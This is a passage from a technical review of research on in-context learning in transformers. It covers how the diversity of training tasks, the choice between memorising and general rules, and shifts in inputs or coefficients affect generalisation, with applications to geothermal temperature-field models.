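The transformers succeeded outside the cap because they did not behave like the optimal Bayesian estimator, which can only choose the nearest vector at the cap's edge. For a 120° cap and a test task at 175°, that vector is 55° away from the true one. The squared error is 2 − 2cos 55°, or about 0.85, where the maximum between two unit vectors is 4. A transformer trained on the same cap has a low error there. Even transformers trained on the 45° cap, well short of the transition, had lower error than the Bayesian estimator near the far pole, though they were still inaccurate. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce the transformers' behavior.

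Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more also generalised to task vectors inside the sphere, with lengths below one, although every training vector had a length of exactly one.

### What generality costs on short contexts

A specialised solution can be more accurate inside the training range when the context is short. Goddard and colleagues compared their transformers with ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about where the task vector lies. The narrow-cap transformers were more accurate than least squares on short contexts inside that range. The wide-cap transformers performed much like least squares, so they had lost most of this advantage.

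A ten-dimensional task has ten unknowns, so ten noiseless examples determine it exactly. With fewer examples, many vectors fit, and least squares usually returns the shortest. Its average squared error after k examples is 1 − k/10, or 0.5 after five and 0.1 after nine. If the task comes from a 15° cap, guessing the pole at the cap's center, with no examples, gives a squared error of at most 0.07, and least squares needs all ten examples to beat that. If the task lies near the opposite pole, the same guess has an error of nearly 4.

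The advantage disappears on long contexts, where the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on tasks from its own cap. This is because least squares becomes exact once it has ten noise-free examples, while the transformer still makes errors.

Field models probably work in the short-context regime, because a real temperature field has far more unknowns than twenty boreholes can determine. If so, training on a more varied set of regions would make a model less accurate in its home region, and its accuracy there would be a poor guide to whether it can transfer.

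### Number and spread together

To see how the number of tasks and their spread interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers, four for each combination of twelve cap sizes and ten task counts from 4 to 2,048. They counted a result as good if its error was below 1 per cent of the largest possible error.

With few tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks even inside the cap, so they had only memorised the training tasks. Training on many tasks from a narrow cap produced a specialised solution, while training on many tasks from a wide cap produced good predictions everywhere. The number of tasks a network needed to predict well everywhere depended on how widely they were spread. Spreading a few tasks over a wide cap made predictions inside the cap worse, perhaps because the tasks were too far apart.

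In this experiment, 2,048 tasks were enough for good predictions at the far pole, whereas Raventós and colleagues put their threshold above 16,000 for an easier kind of test. These results are compatible because 2,048 is the number of tasks at which the error becomes small, while their threshold is the number at which more data stops encouraging memorisation.

The transition also appears outside linear regression, but at other angles. It came at about 135° when the transformer had to predict a yes-or-no label given by the sign of w·x. Goddard and colleagues then used a small neural network with twelve weights as the task. The transition came near 60° when they drew all twelve weights from a cap on a single sphere, and near 135° when they drew the weights of each of its two layers from a cap on a separate sphere. The functions are the same in both cases and only their description and sampling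 differ, so the angle cannot depend on the functions alone.

Inputs may need variety too. When the task vectors covered the whole sphere and the inputs came only from a cap, the researchers saw a less clear-cut transition at about 105°.

### Combining what training kept apart

The cap experiments have no supporting theory because the Bayesian integrals over a cap are intractable. Proofs become possible if we describe the task space differently. Suppose that in half of our training regions temperature changes only with depth, and in the other half only with distance from a fault. We can describe each task with two numbers, one for each effect. Training then includes tasks like (a, 0) and (0, b) but never (a, b), however many such regions we add. Can a model trained this way handle a region with both effects?

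Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, prove that a very simple transformer can. They replace the two numbers with two subspaces at right angles, each with r dimensions, and draw every training task from one subspace or the other. Their model has one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the exponential in the usual formula. With the best weights, its prediction from m observations is

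ŷ = (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ·Ax)

where x is the query and A is a matrix fixed by training. If the inputs are independent standard normal vectors, this approaches w·Ax as m grows. And when the training contexts are long, the best A is the projection onto the span of the training tasks, meaning all the vectors we can make by adding them together in any proportions. The projection keeps every component of w inside the span and removes the rest. A task like (a, b) is inside the span, so the model recovers it completely, although such tasks had zero probability in training.

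Exact Bayesian updating would not transfer to combinations of the two subspaces, because its prior contains only the subspaces themselves. With enough observations, it would settle on a task from one of them. Linear attention cannot represent a choice between subspaces, and its best compromise happens to cover the combinations too. As with the caps, the model transfers because it fails to match exact Bayesian updating.

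Outside the span of the training tasks, the model's error is predictable. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, show that if the training tasks span q dimensions and the test tasks are tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the error approaches q sin²θ plus the noise variance. With q = 10 and a tilt of 30°, the error is 2.5 above the noise variance, a quarter of the worst case. More observations can't remove this excess, because the matrix A has already discarded the information. At 90° the model recovers nothing, and Goddard and colleagues mention an experiment in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to their training tasks.

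These proofs rest on strong assumptions. The tasks and the attention are linear, and the inputs are independent and have the same distribution in training and testing. The guarantees also require long contexts. For two five-dimensional subspaces without noise, the 2025 paper guarantees an excess error below 0.5, a tenth of the worst case, when each context has more than 99 examples, and below 0.05 when it has more than 1,089. Fewer examples may be enough, but twenty observations are far below both thresholds.

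Kwon and colleagues also trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch with 150 examples per context, and found the same pattern. In a nonlinear version of the experiment, each training curve was a multiple of one of three cosines. The transformer predicted mixtures of all three with negligible error. When they trained it on only one of the cosines, the error grew as the test curves moved away from that cosine.

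Covering the span does not explain the cap result. Even a 15° cap contains vectors that lean a little in every direction, so it spans the whole ten-dimensional space. If only the span mattered, training on the smallest cap would be enough, at least with long contexts. The linear formula also cannot produce the failure Goddard and colleagues observed. Reversing the sign of every measured value reverses its prediction, so it is exactly as accurate at the far pole as at the near one, whatever its training. Their transformers must have learned something that the formula cannot express, such as a bias toward tasks near the pole.

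With limited data, the amount of variation among the training tasks in each direction also matters. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the exact error of a similar linear model when the training and test tasks vary differently, in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. Adding training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks lay along the direction in which the training tasks varied most, but could increase it when the test tasks lay along a direction in which the training tasks hardly varied. They also summarized the mismatch between training and test tasks as a single number. In a small nonlinear transformer, ranking the test distributions by this number matched their ranking by error almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99).

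They also found that the best training distribution sometimes differs from the test distribution. When training tasks were scarce, concentrating them on fewer directions than the test tasks covered could lower the error, because the model learned those directions well instead of learning all of them poorly. Too much concentration raised the error again, and the benefit shrank as the number of training tasks grew.

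### Mixed tasks in functions, software and translation

An experiment on similar curves had less encouraging results for combinations. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one GPT-2 transformer on multiples of five functions: sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x. For a second transformer, they replaced sin 3x with sums of sin x and sin 2x. Both transformers trained on the same amount of data and the same number of function types, but only the second one's training data included functions added together.

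Both transformers predicted the four shared functions almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues then tested them on sums, six of which were new to both. After 30 to 40 examples, the squared error on these six averaged about 0.051 for the first transformer and 0.0017 for the second. Random guessing gave about 0.14. A single kind of sum in training was enough for the second transformer to handle most of the others. Products were harder. The error on them kept falling as the researchers added more kinds of product to the training data.

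The first transformer mostly failed and the one in the cosine experiment succeeded, although both were trained on curves from one function at a time and tested on curves that combined the functions. The successful experiment used longer contexts (150 examples rather than 40) and different functions. Context length is a plausible cause, given how many examples the theory requires, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell. A model trained on separate effects may not combine them correctly from a short context.

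Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on software tools. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, to turn a user's instruction into calls to an API (an interface that lets one program request a service from another). They trained one version on instructions that need a single tool, and another on a mixture of the same size that included instructions needing several tools. The mixture contained none of the tool combinations in the test.

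| Training data | Several tools, no examples in prompt | Several tools, 16 examples | One tool, no examples | One tool, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-tool instructions | 24.1% | 26.3% | 28.1% | 29.8% |
| Mixed instructions | 29.0% | 32.0% | 28.9% | 30.9% |

The examples in the prompt were of the same kind as the test instructions. Mixed training helped in every column, even on the single-tool instructions that the first version had specialised in. But on several-tool instructions, 4.9 points of the 5.7-point difference were present without any examples in the prompt. The examples added 3.0 points after mixed training and 2.2 points after single-tool training. This is good evidence that varied training improves a model, but much weaker evidence that it improves in-context conditioning.

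In translation, more varied training helped with mixed-language sentences but clearly hurt ordinary German-to-English translation. The researchers trained models from scratch on English and German, then trained some on a single direction of translation and another on sentences that mixed the two languages. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. With examples in the prompt, the mixed model scored 37.7 when turning mixed sentences into English, against 34.7 for the better of the two single-direction models. On ordinary German-to-English translation, the mixed model scored 24.4, against 26.7 for the model trained for that direction.

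### What each study means by diversity

All of these researchers write about task diversity, but they vary different things and test on different kinds of new task.

| Study | What varied in training | What was new in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Number of task vectors | More vectors from the same distribution |
| Cagnetta and Christensen | Number of topics and amount of text | More topics from the same distribution |
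| Goddard and colleagues | Width of the cap and number of vectors | Vectors outside the cap |
| Kwon and colleagues | Directions that the subspaces span | Combinations of the subspaces, and tasks outside their span |
| Letey and colleagues | Number of tasks and their variation in each direction | Tasks with a different pattern of variation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kinds of task in the mixture | Combinations absent from the mixture |

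None of the thresholds transfers directly to field data. The 120° result depends on the angle between tasks, and Goddard and colleagues point out that problems outside the linear setting have no obvious measure of similarity. Someone could invent one, for example by describing each region by its gradient, rock conductivity and groundwater flow. This is risky because, in the twelve-weight networks, changing how the same functions were described moved the transition from about 60° to about 135°.

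Counting tasks is no easier. The 2¹⁴ figure counts independent draws from a known distribution, but In-Context Earth's neighbourhoods overlap, so a hundred thousand of them might contain as much variety as a few hundred separate regions, or as several thousand. Drilling is also uneven because companies drill where they expect oil, gas or usable heat, so some kinds of rock appear often and others hardly at all. The synthetic studies mostly spread their tasks evenly over the training range, but a field dataset can lack examples in the middle of its range as well as beyond its edges.

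Even with a perfect count of the training tasks, we would need to know the threshold for the particular network, and we have seen that thresholds vary with network size, weight decay, noise and the amount of data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, also describes the evidence on training diversity as coming from settings narrower than in-context learning in general. For a field model, the practical alternative is to remove whole geological provinces from the training data, retrain, and measure how quickly accuracy in those provinces falls.

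## How does training arrive at a rule that works on unfamiliar data?

A network trained on a finite set of tasks gets its lowest training error by memorising them. Training only works to lower that error, yet many transformers in these experiments learned a general rule instead, though some learned it early and later lost it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both facts by a trade-off between fit and simplicity. They trained transformers to guess the next ball drawn from an urn, perform linear regression, and label noisy items. For each task they wrote down two ideal predictors, one memorising and one general, like those of Raventós and colleagues.

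Each training task is an urn containing balls of, say, eight colours in fixed proportions. As with Cagnetta and Christensen's topics, the memorising predictor infers which training urns the balls drawn so far probably came from, while the general predictor counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two:

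prediction = m × memorising prediction + (1 − m) × general prediction

The weight m depends on the number of training steps, N, and on the training tasks:

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

This is Bayes' rule again, now comparing two whole predictors as training proceeds. η is the log odds in favour of memorising. In the first term, ΔL is the general predictor's average loss on the training data minus the memorising predictor's, so it is positive whenever memorising fits the data better. The exponent 1 − α accounts for real networks learning less and less from each step, whereas an ideal Bayesian learner would gain equally strong evidence from every step.

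The second term penalises complexity. In theory, K is the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor, a length nobody can compute. Wurgaft and colleagues compress each predictor's code and any data it needs, and use the compressed file's size in place of K. The general predictor is a few lines of code. The memorising predictor also needs a table of all the training tasks, so its file grows with their number. The exponent β converts file size into difficulty for a transformer.

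Early in training there is little evidence and the complexity penalty dominates, so the network follows the general rule. The evidence then builds up until it outweighs the penalty.

### Losing an early general solution

Suppose that α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and the complexity penalty is 20. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) We test the network on a new urn that has produced 60 red balls out of 120. The general predictor gives the next ball a 61/128 (0.48) chance of being red. If the most similar training urn is 30 per cent red, the memorising predictor gives 0.30.

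| Training steps | Weight on memorising | Predicted chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.48 |
| 30,000 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 40,000 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 50,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 90,000 | 0.99995 | 0.30 |

Most of the change happens between 30,000 and 50,000 steps. The error on the training urns keeps falling throughout, so someone watching only that error would think the network was still improving. Researchers call it transient generalisation when a network approaches the general predictor and then moves away from it. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this clearly in transformers trained on 64 regression tasks.

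Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N* = (complexity penalty / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

In our example the exponent is 2, so doubling the penalty moves the crossover from 40,000 steps to 160,000. Adding training tasks also shrinks ΔL, because memorising a large enough collection of urns gives almost the same predictions as the general rule. If ΔL halves as well, the crossover moves to 640,000 steps. With enough tasks, the crossover may come so late that nobody trains long enough to see it, which would look like a task-diversity threshold.

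### How well the formula predicts real networks

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 combinations of problem and network settings, each with eleven training runs that differed in the number of tasks. For each combination, they fitted only α, β and γ on 80 per cent of the results and held back the rest. The formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions. It agreed with the transformers 92 per cent of the time on labelling, and the rank correlation was 0.97 on urns. Without α, the formula predicted memorising much earlier than it occurred. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased, so the complexity penalty appears to be smaller for larger networks.

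The formula scores impressively with only three fitted numbers, but it applies only after an initial period of training, once a mixture of the two predictors describes the network reasonably well. In three of the labelling combinations, the file sizes gave the wrong answer and the researchers multiplied one of the sizes by five. They also scored the formula on sequences from the training tasks, so applying it to a new urn, as we did above, is an extrapolation. However, the transformers' measured error on new urns fell and then rose again, which is consistent with the formula.

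It is still unclear whether every network memorises eventually. Raventós and colleagues claim that, above a threshold number of tasks, more training only brings a transformer closer to the general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues reject this. In their runs with 256 and 512 regression tasks, the transformer moved closer to both the general and the memorising predictor, and faster towards the memorising one. But 512 tasks is far below the threshold of roughly 16,000 that Raventós and colleagues found, so this evidence is weak. In their urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for up to 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512 to look for the crossover. The networks in these long runs moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted.

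Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, find signs of a real limit on memorisation. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, the network memorised them before a general rule could form. With more, it learned the general rule first and lost it later. The delay before this loss grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance to a critical number of chains, so halving that distance would roughly quadruple the delay. They think the general rule lasts indefinitely above the critical number because the network can no longer store and retrieve the chains reliably.

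### General rules as unfinished memorising

The formula treats the general and memorising solutions as separate competitors. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general solution is a simplified version of the memorising one. They study the linear regression problem of Raventós and colleagues with kernel regression, which combines fixed features and never learns new ones, so they can calculate the order in which it learns things.

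The model learns in three phases. At first it predicts every value from the average training task. In the second phase, it adds a sum of the observed values, each weighted by the similarity between its input and the query. Apart from scaling and a correction for the average task, the result is the linear attention formula that Kwon and colleagues analysed, and it works on new tasks. In the third phase, the model learns finer statistics of the training tasks, such as skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are), which pull its predictions towards the individual tasks it was trained on.

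The model learns the general rule second because the mean and covariance of a normal distribution determine it completely. A model that has learned only the mean and covariance of its training tasks treats them as a sample from a normal distribution, which they are in this experiment. Anything it learns after that reflects chance features of the particular sample.

The second-phase rule is approximate. On average, it recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the task vector, where L is the number of observations and d is the number of dimensions. This fraction is 64 per cent for 16 observations in eight dimensions and 96 per cent for 96 observations in three dimensions.

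If this account is right, a few well-placed tasks could be enough for a network to learn a rule that works on new ones. Turnbull and Simon tried four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that their average was zero and they varied equally in every direction. A network with fixed features predicted new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorised the original four after a billion training samples.

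They also trained twelve-layer transformers, which do learn features, on three sets of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance. On an ordinary random set, the transformer learned the general rule and then began to memorise. On a symmetric set with the excess kurtosis cut to 30 per cent of its original value, it began to memorise later. On a symmetric set with no excess kurtosis, it kept the general rule throughout training.

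This result is hard to explain with the compression measure. The last two sets contain the same number of tasks and should take about the same space to store, yet the transformer began to memorise only one of them. The number of tasks may matter mainly because larger random samples look more like the distribution they came from. However, Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and real temperature fields do not follow such a convenient distribution.

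### Heavier tails in the training tasks

A designer who wants to delay memorising might therefore choose training tasks that look as normal as possible. For tasks far outside the usual range, Azizian and Hasan give a reason to do the opposite. They prove a bound on how far the tasks that an exact Bayesian predictor infers are, on average, from the true one. After n observations, the part of this bound that depends on the prior is proportional to

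log(1 / π(θ)) / n

where π(θ) is the prior density at the true task θ. A rare task therefore needs more observations, but the cost grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

We can apply this to the temperature gradients from earlier, using a normal prior centred on 25 °C/km with a standard deviation of 5. If we measure gradients in units of 5 °C/km, the logarithm is 8.9 for a region at 45 °C/km. The logarithm is 4.7 under a Student's t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale. At 65 °C/km the figures are 32.9 and 7.2, so the heavy-tailed t prior needs less than a quarter as many observations to bring this term to the same value. With either prior, the true error may be smaller than the bound.

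Training on heavy-tailed task distributions can help transformers handle unfamiliar tasks, but the benefit depends on having enough training tasks. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from normal and Student's t distributions with equal variance, then tested them on tasks shifted away from the centre. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, the normal distribution gave the lowest error for small shifts, while the heavy-tailed ones did better for large shifts. The heavy-tailed distributions lost that advantage when there were few training tasks.

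A shortage of training tasks increases error more when the values within each task are strongly correlated. Azizian and Hasan also trained transformers on random processes whose values depend on their distant past. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on unshifted tasks when this dependence was strong, but barely changed it when the dependence was weak. Borehole readings from one neighbourhood are also strongly correlated, so a similar problem may well arise with them.

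### Training on one system and forecasting another

The studies described so far all train on several tasks from a designed family. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) instead train on a single dynamical system from a database of differential equations. They record the system's first variable over time and round each value to one of 100 levels. A transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer learns to predict the next value from up to 512 earlier ones. They then freeze its weights and give it a recording of a different system.

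Here, the context set is the recent past and the query is the next time step. The second system follows different equations, so both the task and the input-output rule are new. Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of systems, training a new transformer each time. The transformers forecast the unfamiliar systems better than simple baselines such as predicting the mean. Those baselines are easy to beat, but the result is still surprising because each transformer had trained on only one system.

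The error on new recordings of the training system fell, rose as the network overfitted, and then fell below its earlier minimum, a pattern known as double descent. The error on the unfamiliar system went through a separate double descent earlier in training, so at times forecasts of one system were improving while forecasts of the other were getting worse. Stopping training at the lowest error on the training system could therefore miss the best point for the unfamiliar one.

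The early rise resembles transient generalisation, but the later fall does not fit the two-predictor formula. In that formula, the weight on memorising can only increase as long as memorising fits the training data better, so a lost general rule should never come back.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether transfer depends on how similar the training and test systems are. They fitted a simple Markov model of how values follow one another in each system and calculated the KL divergence between the two models. Across 500 pairs of systems, the rank correlation between this divergence and the transformer's error was 0.72. A network that relied only on the context would do equally well whichever system it had trained on, so the training system probably still influences the forecasts. Some of the correlation may also come from test systems that are hard for any model to predict.

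### Reconstructing the hidden state

Bao and colleagues infer that the transformers follow a two-step rule. The first step deals with the variables that the recording leaves out.

If a sensor records only a pendulum's position, it takes two successive readings to determine whether the pendulum is moving left or right at the bottom of its swing. Delay embedding applies this idea by replacing a system's hidden state with a list of recent values. Floris Takens proved that if a system's long-run motion occupies d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive values are generally enough to recover the essential shape of that motion, or five values for two dimensions.

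The second step is to count what happened after earlier visits to the same state. Suppose the context is

1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2

and we want the next value. The last value is 2. It has been followed by 3 twice and by 1 twice, so looking at single values leaves us with an even choice. But the last two values are 1 and 2, and both earlier times this pair occurred, the next value was 3. The general formula is

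P(next is j | current state is i) = (c_ij + a_j) / (n_i + Σ a_j)

Here c_ij is the number of times state i was followed by j, n_i is the number of times anything followed i, and the a's are small constants that act like observations added in advance. If each a is 0.1, the chance of a 3 is 2.1/2.3, or 0.91. For single values it would be 2.1/4.3, or 0.49. The rule contains no information about any particular system, so it works equally well on a new one.

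The full table of these probabilities approximates the system's transfer operator, which describes how a probability distribution over states changes over time. The table's leading eigenvector gives the long-run share of time the system spends in each region. The next few eigenvectors show regions where the system stays for a long time before moving on.

### Evidence for the two-step rule

To test the first step, Bao and colleagues used the Lorenz-96 equations, in which they could set the number of variables from 3 to 25. They gave a recording of a single Lorenz-96 variable to transformers trained on low-dimensional systems. They then measured how many past values a Markov chain needed to best match the transformer's predictions. That number rose in proportion to the dimension of the system's long-run motion, although a recording of one variable doesn't directly show that dimension. The effective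 dimension of the attention pattern also rose.

For the second step, they built a transition table from the transformer's predictions and compared it with one calculated from all the system's variables. The leading eigenvalues, which determine how quickly the effect of the system's starting state fades, matched closely, so the transformer had captured the slowest parts of the motion from one variable alone.

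Context length provides a further check. If a state has r possible successors and the context contains n visits to it, estimating the successor probabilities by counting gives an expected KL divergence of about (r − 1)/(2n). For a state with five successors that the system occupies 2 per cent of the time, a context of 512 values contains about ten visits, so the expected divergence is about 0.20. Doubling the context halves it. In the experiments, the error in the long-run distribution of the transformers' forecasts also fell roughly in inverse proportion to context length.

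Next-value predictions improved much less. When Bao and colleagues retrained their models with longer contexts, the training error kept falling, but the error on unfamiliar systems soon levelled off. They suggest this is because the counting rule needs only short stretches of the sequence.

Literal counting can't be the whole explanation, because with 100 levels, three successive values make a million possible states, and a context of 512 values can contain very few of them. The transformer must somehow treat similar states alike. The evidence comes from average predictions and attention patterns, so it does not show exactly how the network does the calculation, but Bao and colleagues do distinguish the rule from copying an earlier stretch of the context.

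In their own two-layer transformers, Gibson and colleagues traced a circuit that counts transitions. The first layer adds to each position a record of the state just before it. The second layer attends to earlier positions whose preceding state matches the current one, and averages the states at those positions. In the memorising circuit, the second layer instead pools information from the whole sequence to identify which training chain produced it. So two layers are enough for transition counting, at least when there are only ten states and none is hidden.

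### Why one system can be enough

Under the fit-and-complexity formula, a model trained on a single urn should go straight to memorising because the table it must store is tiny. A chaotic system may be different because its transition table is enormous, while the counting rule is just as simple. A long recording also passes through many local patterns, so each stretch of 512 values is a slightly different problem. This explanation is plausible, but Bao and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either solution.

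The standard of success also differs. Raventós and colleagues asked when a transformer matches the best possible predictor on new tasks, whereas Bao and colleagues showed that it beats simple baselines, with errors that grow as the systems become less alike. Training on one system can apparently produce a rule that is usable but not accurate.

Training on more systems does help. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025), from the same group, trained a larger transformer on about 20,000 chaotic systems made by altering and coupling 129 known ones. The group excluded 20 of the 129 and all their descendants from training, then tested the model on about 9,300 of these excluded systems. With the total amount of data fixed, the error on unseen systems fell as the number of different training systems rose. *ChaosNexus* (2025) found the same with another model, and that longer recordings of the same systems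 hardly helped. Neither study shows whether the extra systems improve the counting rule or teach the network something else.

How much memorising helps therefore depends on how easily the network can recognise a task it has seen before, as well as on the number of training tasks. In-Context Earth shifts and rotates the coordinates, which makes a stored map of American temperatures harder to use, so memorising improves the fit less. That should favour a rule based on the local readings, even in a model trained on a single country.

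## Under which shifts does conditioning fail?

A network can learn a general rule and still fail on unfamiliar data, because training also fits the rule to the training data. Early results showed little sign of this. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a transformer trained on linear functions of twenty inputs performed about as well as least squares on new functions. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 after twenty examples and below 0.001 after forty. The paper concludes that the model had an algorithm for functions "very different from those seen during training", but the new functions came from the training distribution. Later researchers changed that distribution, and their results depend heavily on what they changed.

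### Inputs with a different spread

The simplest shift is a change in how widely the inputs are spread. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, calculated its effect on a transformer with linear attention whose layers all share the same weights. Each layer performs one step of gradient descent, adjusting the current estimate of the task to reduce its mismatch with the observations. The best step size depends on how much the inputs vary, and training fixes it at the best value for the training inputs.

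The one-dimensional case shows what goes wrong. Let each value be y = w·x, where w defines the task, and let c be the variance of the new inputs divided by the variance of the training inputs. The estimate starts at zero, and each layer updates it as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + c × (w − old estimate)

Each layer therefore multiplies the remaining error by 1 − c. If c is 1, the first layer finds w exactly. If w is 1 and c is 0.5, the estimates after four layers are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94. If c is 2.5, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimates are 2.5, −1.25, 4.4 and −4.1. With a training variance of 1 and tasks for which w² averages 1, the mean squared error after L layers is

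error = c(1 − c)^(2L)

| Variance ratio c | 1 layer | 4 layers | 8 layers | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.000008 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.006 | 0.00002 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 5.6 | 64 | 1,642 | 2.5 |

The model fails when the variance doubles, which takes a standard deviation only 41 per cent larger than in training. Extra layers reduce the error below that point but increase it above.

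For any number of dimensions, the formula of Bordelon and colleagues is

error = tr Ω′ [(I − Σ⁻¹Σ′)^L]ᵀ Σ′ (I − Σ⁻¹Σ′)^L

where Σ and Σ′ are the covariances of the training and new inputs, Ω′ is the covariance of the new task vectors, and tr averages the diagonal entries. One bad direction is enough to ruin the prediction. Suppose the training inputs have a variance of 4 from north to south and 1 from east to west, and the new inputs have the reverse. The total variance is unchanged, but the east–west ratio is 4, so each layer multiplies the error in that direction by −3. In their own test, Bordelon and colleagues gradually rotated the input covariance, and the error rose at every depth they tried.

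The formula assumes noiseless values and training that ran to completion on a single input covariance. It also assumes unlimited observations, so adding more can't fix this failure. The training tasks' covariance does not appear in the formula, so new tasks add no further error here as long as the training tasks varied in every direction. I would not expect an ordinary transformer to reach errors like 64 or 1,642, because its softmax attention and normalisation layers limit how large its estimates can get.

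Bordelon and colleagues also trained the model on inputs whose covariance was randomly rotated from one context set to the next. Tuning the step size to particular directions doesn't help in this setting, so the model learns gradient descent with the same step size in every direction. This makes it robust to rotations, but one layer is no longer enough even with unlimited observations, and the remaining error shrinks only as layers are added.

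The rotations changed the directions in which the inputs varied, but every context set had the same overall spread, so the single step size is still tuned to that spread. In one dimension there is nothing to rotate, so this training would leave the table above unchanged. A model would presumably need training inputs with different overall spreads to handle a new one.

### Inputs in new directions

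With unlimited observations, the linear model depends on the inputs only through their covariance. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* that a one-layer transformer with softmax attention can fail even when the covariance stays the same.

Deng and colleagues restrict inputs to K orthogonal unit vectors, each of which appears equally often in every context set. The task is again linear and, in the main analysis, noiseless, so the model only has to find the observations whose input matches the query and copy their value. At test time, they replace the K training vectors with K new ones and keep the distribution of tasks the same.

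After training, the attention score between an observation's input u′ and the query u is proportional to

u′ᵀ(VVᵀ − v̄v̄ᵀ)u

where the columns of V are the training vectors and v̄ is their sum, scaled to length one. The first term measures how well the two inputs match within the space that the training vectors span. The second removes the part that all the training vectors have in common, which was no help in telling them apart.

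Deng and colleagues prove that attention becomes uniform in two cases. In the first, the new vectors are all at right angles to the training vectors, so every score is zero and the model returns the plain average of the observed values for any query. In the second, the new vectors span the same space as the training vectors but the query equals v̄, so the two terms cancel and every score is again zero.

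If the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and we rotate both by 45 degrees, one of the new inputs is (0.71, 0.71), which is v̄. A query at this input gets half its prediction from the matching observations and half from the others. With K possible inputs, the expected squared error of such a prediction is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 here. Always predicting zero has an expected squared error of 1.

The rotation does not change the covariance of the inputs, so the formula of Bordelon and colleagues gives an error of zero for the same shift. Checking the covariance of new inputs is therefore not enough for a softmax model. However, Deng and colleagues train on a single fixed set of K vectors, about as little variety as a training set can have, so their result shows how badly attention can do after such training. A model trained on many sets of inputs might never discard the common part.

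They also looked for the same pattern in BERT, an older language model. They trained it on pairs of sentences from fiction and tested it on government, telephone, magazine and travel text. The error rose with distance from the fiction data for the first three and stayed roughly level for travel writing. This was ordinary classification, without a context set of labelled examples, so it is only weak evidence about in-context conditioning.

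### Larger values than in training

The failures described so far come from shifts in the inputs. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, changed the target functions instead. They trained twelve-layer transformers on polynomials of degree one to six, drawing both the inputs and the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. The transformers received up to 41 points with noiseless values. Seven such points are enough to determine a polynomial of degree six or lower, so the context set nearly always determined the target function exactly.

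They then drew the coefficients from a wider range, −σ to σ, and left the inputs unchanged. Least squares remained exact. For straight lines, the transformer's mean squared error rose from 0.000009 at σ = 1 to 0.04 at σ = 2 and 27 at σ = 10. The curves for the other degrees looked similar.

Naim and colleagues call this a cliff. Some of the rise is unavoidable because larger coefficients give larger values, which increase the squared error. Divided by the mean square of the true values, the error is about 2 per cent at σ = 2, 15 per cent at σ = 3, 37 per cent at σ = 5 and 65 per cent at σ = 10. This is still a severe failure on a problem that two points are enough to solve, but the relative error rises less steeply than the raw error, and the transformer never does worse than predicting zero.

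Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, made a similar comparison with gradient descent. Each of their problems has five unknown weights and twenty noiseless equations. When they made the unknown weights ten times larger, a twelve-layer transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸. If the transformer's answers had scaled with the data, its squared error would have grown by a factor of 100. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept the same order of magnitude of precision. The transformer's very small starting error makes the factor look more dramatic, but its behavior is clearly different from gradient descent's.

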